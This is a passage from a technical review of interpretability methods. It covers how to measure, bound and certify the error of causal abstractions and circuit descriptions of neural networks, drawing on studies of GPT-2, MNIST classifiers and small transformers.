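Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the maximum error instead of the mean. They call a high-level model an α-approximate abstraction if its predictions are within α of the translated low-level result for every allowed intervention and every setting of the background factors. When α = 0, this is the exact condition. Their example is a climate model that describes El Niño with one variable for wind and one for sea temperature, in place of detailed maps of both.

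The user chooses how to measure the distance. For example, if a model predicts both height and gender, a researcher who only cares about height can give gender errors a weight of 0.

Beckers and colleagues also define milder versions for models with random background factors. One averages the error over those factors and takes the maximum only over interventions. Another gives the probability that the error reaches some threshold β, for users who worry about serious errors but not small ones. A third handles high-level interventions that can be carried out in many ways. For example, superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest could in principle set the room to 70°F, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do that. This version weights each low-level intervention by its probability, averages the error for each high-level intervention, and takes the highest of these averages.

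When B1 is assigned to H1 alone, swaps that set B1 to 1 fail in 2 of 8 cases and swaps that set it to 0 fail in 3 of 8, so this last version gives 3/8. The table compares the summaries for both examples.

| Summary | Rounding before adding | B1 assigned to H1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 5/16 |
| Highest mean for any one high-level intervention | 4.5 | 3/8 |
| 90th percentile | 10 | 1 |
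| Maximum | 10 | 1 |

### Errors that add up

Researchers often simplify a model in several steps and check each new version only against the one before. This is safe only if small errors at each step guarantee a small total error. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) shows that Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure, gives no such guarantee. KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes from another. It is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit.

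In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification removes one air conditioner's influence, and the second removes the other's. With both machines at their highest setting, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second. The divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52, more than the 0.61 the two steps add up to. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest value, and the final one gives about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give a probability of about 0.012.) They also prove that the total divergence can be arbitrarily large, no matter how small the divergence of each step is.

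They use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. Suppose a fair coin flip determines which of two distributions an outcome is drawn from. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the flip, and the distance is its square root. The distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no possible outcomes in common.

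For each high-level intervention, Rischel and Weichwald randomly choose a way to carry it out from a stated distribution, run the low-level model, translate the result, and compare the distribution of results with the high-level prediction. The error is the largest difference over all high-level interventions. They prove that the error of two steps together is never more than the sum of their separate errors. For the air conditioners, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and together they have an error of 0.37.

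Beckers and colleagues let users choose a distance between outcomes. Rischel and Weichwald object that users would have to decide how much each high-level variable matters before knowing whether it is a good variable. They also argue that someone who knows what task the description is for can test it on that task directly.

Their own measure ignores the size of an error, as the rounding example shows. If we carry out "add 10 and 20" with random numbers from 10 to 19 and from 20 to 29, the translated sum is 30 with probability 0.55 and 40 with probability 0.45, while the high-level model always predicts 30. The Jensen–Shannon distance is about 0.52, and it would still be 0.52 if the wrong answers were off by 1,000 instead of 10. Anyone who wants to use the sum as an estimate needs a distance that reflects the size of the error.

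Later work has not settled on one distance. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) leave the distance unspecified in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, but they still take its maximum over every choice of variables to intervene on and variables to predict.

### When the mean misleads, and when the maximum does

With arbitrary numbers as inputs, the equality network leaks when both pairs differ but one difference is less than 1/199 of the other. If we draw all four inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens in about 0.67% of runs. The mean error is therefore 0.0067, while the maximum is 1.

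The mean makes the circuit look almost perfect, but that mean holds only for inputs like these. Suppose the inputs are lengths of up to a metre, and someone enters the first pair in millimetres and the second in metres. The first difference is then usually hundreds of times larger than the second, and the circuit is wrong in about 87% of runs.

Even the 0.67% figure is weak evidence for the circuit. Two random real numbers practically never match exactly, so the circuit outputs C = 1 on all these inputs. A description consisting only of "C is always 1" would have the same mean error. To test the circuit's comparisons, we have to include matching pairs.

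A mean can also hide a rare but important failure. Suppose the lender's network from the first section uses the postcode for one applicant in 10,000. The mean error is then 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 random applicants would miss the problem about 90% of the time. An auditor who has to say whether the postcode ever influences a decision can't rely on the mean error. It is even less useful against an attacker, who looks for inputs where the description fails rather than sampling from our distribution.

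The maximum has the opposite problem. Beckers and colleagues point out that people often use an abstraction precisely to exclude rare low-level cases. For example, the ideal gas law describes gases in equilibrium, and taking the maximum over every possible arrangement of the molecules would make the law look useless. If the distance can only be 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 whether a description fails once or always. The equality circuit with real-valued inputs gets the same worst-case error as a description chosen at random.

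The maximum is more informative when the distance measures the size of an error. In the rounding example, we know from the maximum that the answer is never more than 10 too low, which we couldn't infer from the mean of 4.5. Sampling can't establish this bound, because the largest error in a sample may be smaller than the true maximum, but here we can work out the maximum from the rules.

### Testing the measures themselves

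*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten systems that already have an agreed high-level description. The systems included a gas, a predator–prey simulation, the MOS 6502 microprocessor and a small transformer compiled from a known program. The paper paired each correct description with deliberately broken ones and checked whether each measure could distinguish them. Measures based on interventions did this best, while those that compare only outputs, or only the information that internal states contain, did not reliably distinguish correct descriptions from broken ones.

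They also introduce their own measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE). It is the mean distance under random interventions, except that some of the interventions disturb low-level variables that the description leaves out. If those variables are irrelevant, disturbing them should change nothing that the description predicts.

Six small test systems each contained a fault that is hard or impossible to see in ordinary runs. The table shows which faults the intervention-based measures detected.

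| Fault in the description | IIA | CAE without the addition | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a resource that affects the prey population | missed | missed | detected |
| Omits a backup path to the output | missed | missed | detected |
| Gives a wrong intermediate value and corrects it later | missed | detected | detected |
| Makes the output depend on a variable that has no effect on it | detected | detected | detected |
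| Gives a wrong rule for a value that no input produces | detected | detected | detected |
| Ignores the effect of an intermediate variable on the output | missed | detected | detected |

The backup path shows why the addition helps. The output is 1 if m is 1, or if exactly one of two omitted variables, a and b, is 1. In ordinary runs the backup path is inactive, so the output always equals m. Swapping m therefore never reveals the backup path, but disturbing a and b does.

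The case of the wrong intermediate value is more debatable. The low-level model computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the description says m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, and they still agree after any swap of m. The description is wrong only because the test compares the two values of m without rescaling. A state map that multiplied the low-level m by 1.5 would make the description exact.

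Two of the results for IIA don't follow from its usual definition. In the last row, the low-level model computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the description gives y = 3x + 2 regardless of m. With x = 0 as the base and x = 1 as the source, the swap sets m to 3. The low-level model then gives y = 5 and the description predicts 2, so an ordinary interchange intervention exposes this fault. Swaps also take their values from actual runs, so they can't test a value that no input produces. These two results must depend on how Méloux and colleagues implemented IIA. The omitted variables are the clearest evidence against relying on IIA alone.

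CAE also depends on the user's judgement about what the description leaves out. In the equality network, K1 to K4 have no counterpart in the circuit, but they carry the two verdicts to the output. If we force K1 to 1 on the input (0, 0, 0, 0), Y becomes 1 and the answer changes to C = 0, while the circuit still gives C = 1. This mismatch would count as an error in CAE, even though we know the description is exact. Méloux and colleagues avoid this by letting the user declare such variables internal, which exempts them from the test, but an incorrect declaration could hide a real backup path.

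Méloux and colleagues designed both CAE and the faults it had to detect. Most of the ten larger systems have no omitted variables, so the support for the addition comes mainly from the small cases. CAE also takes the state map as given, as they acknowledge, so it doesn't rule out a match that an overly flexible map created.

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a correct description from a broken one, but rare faults took more. In one experiment, the compiled transformer ranked a list of numbers, and the wrong description failed only when the first number was the smallest. This happens in 1/ℓ of lists of length ℓ, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to ℓ. In general, finding a fault that affects a fraction p of cases takes on the order of 1/p interventions, however large the network is.

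### The kind of ablation and the choice of output score

Researchers often claim only that a small part of a trained network is enough to produce some behaviour, without naming an algorithm. They call such a part a circuit, but we call it a subnetwork to avoid confusion with logic circuits. To test the claim, they ablate the rest of the network, which means replacing its activations with values that carry no information about the current input. They call the score on this test faithfulness.

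Even in our small network, the choice of replacement values can change how far off a description appears. Suppose someone claims that the equality network doesn't need H1. Setting H1 to 0 lowers accuracy to 75%, and replacing it with its value on a random input lowers accuracy to 69% on average. Holding H1 at its mean of 0.25 lowers accuracy to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer, because the network then treats every first pair as different.

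Researchers often rescale such scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses this formula, with mean ablation:

```
faithfulness = (subnetwork − all ablated) / (full network − all ablated)
```

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) counts a score of 1 as perfect. In our example, accuracy is 50% with everything ablated and 100% for the full network. The network therefore scores 0.5 when H1 is replaced with zeros, 0.375 with random values and 0 with the mean.

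Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that such choices can substantially change the scores of real language models. They list six: the size of the parts, whether to ablate parts or the connections between them, the replacement values, the token positions, whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one, and whether to intervene on the subnetwork or on everything else. No two of the earlier studies they compared made the same six choices. One response is to report several versions. For example, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same sets of attention heads by removing them and by patching them in both directions.

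The measured error also depends on how the output is scored. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and one can compare either the most likely token or the whole distribution. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), researchers first trained models further so that each behaviour depended on fewer parts. Of the four tasks, subject-verb agreement had the largest KL divergence between the subnetwork and the further-trained model that contains it, with a median of 0.254 against 0.048 for indirect object identification. Yet it was also the only task on which the subnetworks were right more often than the original model before the extra training, at 77.7% against 76.4%. The researchers suggest that ablation removed pathways that had been interfering with the right answer. The two scores use different models for comparison, so the extra training may account for part of the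 contrast.

Two measures of an ablation's effect can disagree. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) describes an ablation in Pythia-1B that shifted the loss by 1.95 standard deviations and the raw score of the correct token by 52.5. Using the common cutoff of about two standard deviations, a researcher who looked only at the loss would have reported no clear effect. The paper recommends reporting both measures, along with accuracy.

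A score also needs a baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 subnetworks with 100 random ones of the same size, and all 75 beat every one of their random counterparts. Size alone therefore doesn't explain their scores, though this doesn't show that the subnetworks are complete.

Very small scores can be wrong for numerical reasons. A KL divergence can't be negative, but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports thousands of negative scores from a standard program that ablates one connection at a time. At the default 32-bit precision, 19%, 46% and 59% of the scores in three GPT-2 experiments were negative or more than 10% off. Nearly all the errors were in scores below about one millionth. The errors hardly changed the ranking of the most important connections, but they changed which minor ones passed the threshold for inclusion in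 the subnetwork.

### What to report with an error figure

Readers can interpret an error figure only if they also know:

- the alignment and the state map, if there is one, as well as any variables the description leaves out and whether anyone disturbed them;
- the variables compared, the distance and its unit, and whether a high score is good or bad;
- the intervention distribution, including where the replacement values came from;
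- the summary, the number of samples with a confidence interval, and the worst case found;
- the network's ordinary accuracy, and the score of a trivial description or a random part of the same size;
- the numerical precision, if the scores are tiny.

The faulty alignment assigns B1 to H1 alone. When all 256 pairs of binary base and source inputs are equally likely, the network and the circuit disagree about C after 5/16 of the swaps. This figure is exact because it covers every pair. The worst-case error is 1, and the mean error is 3/8 for swaps that set B1 to 0. For comparison, the network solves the task perfectly without swaps, and a neuron with no influence on the output would have a mean error of 1/2.

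## Bounding the error

We ran every pair of inputs for the faulty alignment, but nobody can do that for a language model, so researchers measure a description's error on a sample and then bound how far off that measurement might be. With enough random trials, they can bound the mean error on the distribution they sampled from. They can also bound the error of each step in the computation and calculate how large the total can become. The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has run.

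### How many trials are enough

Suppose each trial is an independent draw from the intervention distribution and has an error between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if network and algorithm disagree and 0 if they agree. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average over n trials is more than ε away from the true mean:

```
P( |average − true mean| > ε )  ≤  2·exp(−2nε²)
```

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most δ = 0.05. Solving for n with a margin of ε = 0.01 gives

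```
n  ≥  ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)  =  ln(40) / 0.0002  ≈  18,444.4
```

so we need 18,445 trials. Halving the margin takes four times as many. The size of the network does not appear in the formula, so the number of trials is the same for thirteen neurons as for a large language model, although each trial costs more.

If no trial fails, we need fewer trials to establish a given bound. When the true error rate is p, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this drops below 5% once p exceeds 0.299%. With 95% confidence, a thousand clean trials therefore bound the error rate at about 0.3%, and n clean trials bound it at about 3/n. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin of 4.3 percentage points for the same thousand trials, because it allows for results that vary as much as possible.

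Both figures allow for rare failures. An error rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures in a million runs, and the worst-case error can be 1 even if every trial was clean. We would need about 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one in 10,000, the rate at which the lender's network used the postcode.

The figures also apply only to the distribution the trials were drawn from. A thousand prompts made by putting different names into one template support a claim only about that template. More trials of the same type can't rule out a false match created by a flexible alignment map.

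Choosing among many candidates weakens the guarantee further. If a researcher tests 100 sites and reports the best one, each site has its own 5% chance of a misleading interval. Dividing the 5% among the 100 sites fixes this, but each site then needs 41,471 trials for the same margin. Picking the best site on one set of trials and measuring its error on a new set often takes fewer trials.

### Checking while the trials run

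These formulas assume that the researcher chose n in advance. A researcher who instead checks the result after every hundred trials and stops when it looks good is more likely to be misled by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this by computing a new interval after each trial. With 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true mean, so the researcher can check the result at any time and stop for any reason.

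The simplest version spreads the permitted 5% over all possible stopping points. After n trials it uses Hoeffding's formula with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) in place of δ. The δₙ add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Being free to stop at any point raises the number of trials needed for a margin of 0.01 from 18,445 to about 139,000.

A second version, based on betting, needs far fewer trials when the results vary little. We assign each candidate value m of the mean error an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets that m is wrong. A trial with error B multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(B − m), where λ is a stake chosen before the trial. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. We can therefore reject every m whose gambler has reached 20 units.

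Suppose all the trials are clean and the gambler betting against m = 0.1 uses λ = −1/2. Each trial multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and after 62 trials it passes 20 units, which rules out an error rate of 10%. Asiaee's procedure, which starts with smaller stakes, needed 64 trials in this situation, and the Hoeffding version needed 889. Across the experiments, betting reduced the number of trials by a factor of 10 to 30.

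The researcher may also search for failures deliberately. A fraction 1 − α of the interventions still comes from the original distribution, and the rest comes from a search that can use everything learned so far. To keep the average unbiased, the researcher weights each result by the intervention's original probability divided by its new one. Suppose one of 10,000 equally likely swaps always fails, the search always picks it, and α = 0.3. The swap now turns up in about 30% of trials, but each failure has a weight of only about 1/3,000, so the weighted average is still 1/10,000. The intervals remain valid because no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is about 1.43 here.

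In Asiaee's comparison, a search guided by past failures needed more trials than ordinary sampling to estimate the mean error. Showing that one description agreed with its network less than 70% of the time took a median of 118 trials with the search and 88 with ordinary sampling. Showing that another agreed at least 90% of the time took 3,800 with the search and 1,217 with ordinary sampling. Failures were common in both cases, at about 45% and 8% of swaps, so there was little need to search for them.

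### Results on MNIST and GPT-2

Asiaee first used a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with over 98% accuracy. The descriptions were smaller networks that kept only some neurons of the second hidden layer. Each trial swapped every kept neuron with probability p in both networks and compared their predicted digits.

With p = 0.5, the best description kept the 256 neurons whose activity varied most, and it agreed with the full network on 69% of trials. None of the descriptions came close to a guarantee of 90%. With p = 0.1, the same description agreed on 99% of trials. The betting version guaranteed at least 90% agreement after 64 trials and at least 95% after 252, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,141 and 6,888. Only the severity of the swaps had changed, so a guarantee is of little use unless it states p.

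The second experiment tested sets of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the task with two names. Each trial copied the heads' activations from a normal prompt into a corrupted one and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name this restored. Thirteen heads restored 97.2% on average, and three heads restored 96.4%. The betting method guaranteed a mean of at least 95% after 357 trials for the thirteen heads and 840 for the three, but the Hoeffding version could not do so within 2,000 trials.

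These guarantees establish that the heads can restore the preference, but not which algorithm the heads carry out. Asiaee makes the same distinction for the whole method, which reliably estimates a chosen score but does not establish whether the description captures the causal structure of interest.

### When the inputs change

A mean error measured on one distribution limits the mean error on another if the two are not too different. Suppose the old distribution gives case x the probability p(x), the new one gives it q(x), and no case becomes more than W times as likely. Since errors are never negative,

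```
new mean  =  Σ q(x)·error(x)  ≤  Σ W·p(x)·error(x)  =  W · old mean
```

The equality circuit has an error of 0.67% on random real inputs. If a new user's inputs make no case more than ten times as likely as it was in that test, the error can rise to at most 6.7%. We can't improve this bound without knowing where the errors are, because the new distribution might make all the failing cases ten times as likely.

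The bound doesn't cover cases that never occurred before, because W is infinite for them. In the earlier mix-up of millimetres and metres, most inputs fell outside the old range, so the error rate could rise to 87%. An attacker who always submits the one failing case in 10,000 makes that case 10,000 times as likely, which raises the bound to 1.

For text, W is usually enormous even if the change seems mild. If each word in a 100-word prompt is chosen independently and becomes 10% more likely, the whole prompt becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰ (about 13,800) times as likely. A bound multiplied by 13,800 is useless unless the old error was almost zero. In practice, researchers who expect different prompts have to take a new sample.

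### Adding up the errors of the steps

If the stages of an algorithm match the network only approximately, we can still bound the total error, provided we know how much later stages magnify earlier errors.

Let fᵢ be step i of the network, gᵢ the matching rule of the algorithm, and τᵢ the state map after that step. Let eᵢ be the largest distance between τᵢ(fᵢ(s)) and gᵢ(τᵢ₋₁(s)) for any state s the network can reach. This is the error that step i adds by itself. Let Lᵢ be the most by which gᵢ can magnify a difference between two inputs, known as its Lipschitz constant. If the algorithm's state is already off by Eᵢ₋₁ when step i begins, the rule turns this into at most Lᵢ·Eᵢ₋₁, and the step adds at most eᵢ:

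```
Eᵢ  ≤  eᵢ + Lᵢ·Eᵢ₋₁
```

Applying this repeatedly from E₀ = 0 gives the total after n steps:

```
Eₙ  ≤  e₁·L₂·L₃···Lₙ  +  e₂·L₃···Lₙ  +  …  +  eₙ
```

With an error of 0.01 at every step and L = 2, the bound on the total error is 0.01 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 0.07 after three steps and 0.01 × 1,023 = 10.23 after ten. If the output lies between 0 and 1, the first bound is informative but the second is useless. With L = 1, the bound after ten steps is 0.10, and with L = 0.5 it stays below 0.02 however many steps there are. The method therefore works well for short computations and for those that shrink differences.

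The bound can be far above the true error because it uses the worst case at every step. In the equality network, suppose each of H1 to H4 is off by at most d. K1 adds or subtracts all four, so it can be off by 4d. The output combines the four K neurons with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the layer-by-layer bound on Y is 3.98 × 4d = 15.92d. But the K neurons all depend on the same two sums, so their errors can't all be at their worst at once. The formula for Y in terms of those sums gives a largest possible error of 4d, so the bound is about four times too large after only two layers.

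A bound on a numerical score also needs a further step before it limits how often the answers differ. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, provides one for networks that choose the answer with the highest score. If every score is off by at most ε, the answer can't change as long as the winner leads by more than 2ε. A disagreement therefore requires a lead of 2ε or less, or an error greater than ε. If D is the mean squared error of the scores, summed over the possible answers, an error greater than ε can occur in at most a share D/ε² of cases. Hence

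```
IIA  ≥  1 − (share of cases with a lead of 2ε or less) − D/ε²
```

Suppose D = 0.01 and we choose ε = 0.5. If the winner always leads by more than 1, IIA is at least 1 − 0.04 = 96%. If the lead is 1 or less in a tenth of cases, the guarantee drops to 86%. A more accurate description can't fully fix this, because even a tiny error may reverse two nearly tied answers.

### Compact proofs

Running a network on every possible input is already a proof, and for the equality network it takes only a few hundred runs. For larger networks, a good description should make a shorter proof possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head, about 8,300 weights and 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

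They found a simple description, in which the model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. To turn this into a proof, they assumed that every part of the model the description doesn't explain takes the values that lower its accuracy the most. This resembles the ablations in the previous section, but with the worst replacement values instead of zeros, means or random ones. The model's actual accuracy is guaranteed to be at least as high as the accuracy that remains under this assumption.

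The first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three distinct numbers each, it must also be right on every input that mixes them. This leaves on the order of 64³ cases to check instead of 64⁴. Shorter proofs check on the order of 64² cases by bounding the parts of the model separately. The table gives averages over 151 trained models.

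| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Check only the simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with a correction | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The correction deals with the same kind of problem as the K neurons did. If two terms depend on the same number and we minimise each separately, the number may take a different value in each, even though it can have only one. Moving most of the shared dependence into one term recovers half of the lost accuracy.

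These theorems are about accuracy, and running the model on every input proves an accuracy of 99.92% without any description. The evidence for the description is that it shortens the proof by a factor of millions and still guarantees a fair share of that accuracy. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the description better. The relation was moderate, with fit explaining at most 41% of the variation.

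The main obstacle was small errors with no visible pattern. When the researchers simplified each of several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in real networks. If so, better descriptions alone will not make worst-case proofs useful, and the researchers suggest looking for guarantees about typical errors instead.

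Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool trained to rebuild the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. The proof uses the same step-by-step recursion but takes the magnification factors from the network's own layers. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bound was informative within a single MLP layer but useless for the whole model.

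Part of the error arises because each neuron responds to several features at once, while the proof approximates its input by the strongest one. On average, that feature accounted for 30% of a neuron's total input. Changing the crosscoder's training raised the share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. Even with this change, the proof can't produce a useful bound for the whole model.

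### Subnetworks with provable guarantees

A proof can also cover infinitely many inputs by following ranges of values through the network. For example, if every coordinate of an input to the equality network is within 0.05 of the corresponding coordinate of (1, 0, 0, 1), both differences lie between 0.9 and 1.1. K1 and K2 are at most 0.2, and K3 and K4 are at least 0.9. The sum inside the last ReLU is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.99 × 1.8, or about −1.38, so Y = 0 and C = 1 on all these inputs, as the circuit predicts.

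The same calculation works only up to a distance of about 0.165, whereas the network agrees with the circuit up to 0.495. The ranges are too wide because they include cases where K1 and K2 are both large, which can't happen. Modern verification programs use tighter calculations and can split a region into smaller ones, but this takes time.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such a program to find subnetworks whose outputs provably stay close to the full network's. They join the full network and a copy of the subnetwork into one larger network with a shared input, and hold the omitted parts of the copy at fixed values. The program must prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance everywhere in a region around given inputs. They delete one part at a time and keep each deletion only if the proof succeeds.

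For comparison, they ran the same search with a test on sampled inputs instead of the proof. The table shows how many of the resulting subnetworks stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The search with proofs guarantees that all of its subnetworks do.

| Images | Sampled search: share that held | Mean size, sampled / proved | Mean time, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 filters | 0.23 s / 50 min |
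| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 neurons | 0.31 s / 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 filters | 0.11 s / 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 filters | 0.01 s / 3 min |

The proved subnetworks are only slightly larger, so in these cases the guarantee mostly takes extra time. But each region is only a small neighbourhood around particular images, and a subnetwork that is safe there may fail on a different image. The networks are standard benchmarks for verification programs, which can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

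Hadad and colleagues also let the replacement values vary over everything the omitted parts could compute from inputs in the region. Depending on the images and the method, 33% to 63% of the subnetworks found by setting omitted parts to zero or to their means passed this stricter test. The proof thus depends less on an arbitrary choice of replacement value.

"Certified" can also refer to stability rather than faithfulness. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a search will return the same subnetwork after a limited number of changes to the dataset. This is useful, but a stable search could still return the wrong subnetwork every time.

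### Why finding the smallest subnetwork is hard

A search that deletes one part at a time can leave unnecessary parts behind. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs, x1 and x2. One part copies x2, two others each copy x1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel out, so the output equals x2. The part that copies x2 would be enough by itself, but the search keeps all three because deleting any one of them changes the output.

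No search is likely to avoid such problems in general. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that for multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network in our thirteen-neuron example, it is NP-complete to decide whether some subnetwork of at most a given size reproduces the network's output on one given input. We can check a proposed subnetwork quickly by running it on that input, but no known method finds one quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

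If the subnetwork has to match on all possible inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Even checking one proposed subnetwork then means ruling out a counterexample among all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also show that the problem remains hard for shallow networks and under the usual kinds of approximation. These results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

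A quasi-minimal subnetwork is a more modest goal and is easy to find. It gives the right output and contains at least one neuron whose removal changes that output, but other neurons in it may be unnecessary. To find one for a given input, we list the neurons in any order and consider deleting them one by one. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at least one deletion must make the output wrong. We can find the subnetwork just before such a deletion by testing what remains after half the deletions, then repeatedly halving the range that has a working subnetwork at one end and a broken one at the other. This takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons.

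Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated searches produce interesting results partly because they are well suited to this easier problem. This would also explain why the subnetworks they find often contain unnecessary parts and stop matching the network on new inputs.

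## Improving a description that only partly fits

When we assign B1 to H1 alone, IIA is 11/16, which rules out an exact match but is higher than the score for a neuron with no influence. Researchers who get an intermediate score like this on a trained model can often use the failures to repair the description.

### Restricting the claim

Every failure in that example involves an input with A1 = 0 and A2 = 1. If we exclude those inputs, the description is exact for the rest. This leaves 12 of the 16 inputs, but only 144 of the 256 pairs of base and source, because a pair drops out if either of its inputs is excluded.

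The restricted claim is true but weaker. On the remaining inputs H2 is always 0, so nobody could learn from them that H2 matters. A user also has to be able to check in advance whether an input meets the restriction, which is possible for "X1 is at least as large as X2" but not for "the inputs on which the description works".

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger and co-authors searched automatically for subsets of inputs on which a description holds. They treated 1,000 examples from a sentence-inference task as points in a graph and joined two points if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted answer. Every point in a clique is joined to every other, so the description holds without exception within it.

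For H1 alone, the 16 inputs form two unconnected cliques, one with the 12 inputs we kept and the other with the four that begin with (0, 1). B1 is always 0 in the smaller clique, so no swap there should change anything, and a neuron with no influence would pass too. A clique therefore supports a description only if the variable takes more than one value in it.

### Finding the missing variable

*Bucketing the Good Apples* turns this search into a method for improving the description. It has four steps:

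1. Choose a task that the model performs reliably, and keep only the inputs it gets right.
2. Find a candidate site for a variable, using DAS or swaps of whole vectors.
3. Build the graph and look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. (Finding the largest clique is NP-hard in general, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds others one at a time.)
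4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. It can use hand-labelled properties of the input or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a long list.

The difference between the groups suggests what the description lacks. In the equality network, the groups differ in whether X2 is greater than X1, which is what H2 records. We can add H2 to the site, as before, or keep H1 and change the algorithm. In the new algorithm, G1 records whether A1 is greater than A2, G2 records whether A2 is greater than A1, and B1 is 1 if G1 and G2 are both 0. H1 then matches G1 on every swap, including those that produce the pair (1, 1).

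The paper's main example is a GPT-2 model trained to evaluate "(o1 and o2) or o3", where o1, o2 and o3 are each a comparison between two tokens. The model was right 99.7% of the time. The researchers deliberately began with a description with no intermediate variables, only the output. At one site in layer 7, swaps transferred the source's answer about 78% of the time. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "o1 and o2" was true. When it is false, the output equals o3, so a site that carries only o3 looks as if it carries the output.

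We can check this explanation against the score. Each of the three parts is true half the time, and we assume they are independent. A site that carries only o3 gives the wrong result when o3 is false in the source and "o1 and o2" differs between source and base. This has probability ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 3/16, so we expect an IIA of 81%, close to the measured 78%.

The researchers then made "o1 and o2" a separate variable and found a site that matched it almost perfectly. They also found an earlier site that matched it only partly, and a second round of grouping there separated out o1, so two rounds recovered the whole formula. The researchers concluded that the model does not use the equivalent formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)". This is encouraging, but they knew the candidate parts in advance. On an unfamiliar task, someone would have to work out what the inputs in each group have in common.

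The method did less to improve descriptions of larger models. Gemma-2, with two billion parameters, was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The proposed variable was the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of the pairs were joined, but the description fitted well when the relevant statement was among the first three or was the last. A classifier based on position selected inputs on which the description had an IIA of 90%, and one based on autoencoder features selected inputs on which it had an IIA of 98%. These results support the description for some inputs, but they don't show how the model handles the six statements in the middle.

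In a test on Llama-3.1, the proposed variable was a city's language, and IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%. Grouping produced dense sets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so these high scores are not evidence of a language variable. The paper also treats the result as a failure, in which the site separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

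### Combining descriptions

If different descriptions fit different inputs, we can use several at once. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They tested seven descriptions, each with a single intermediate variable that held one of the numbers, the sum of two, or the sum of all three.

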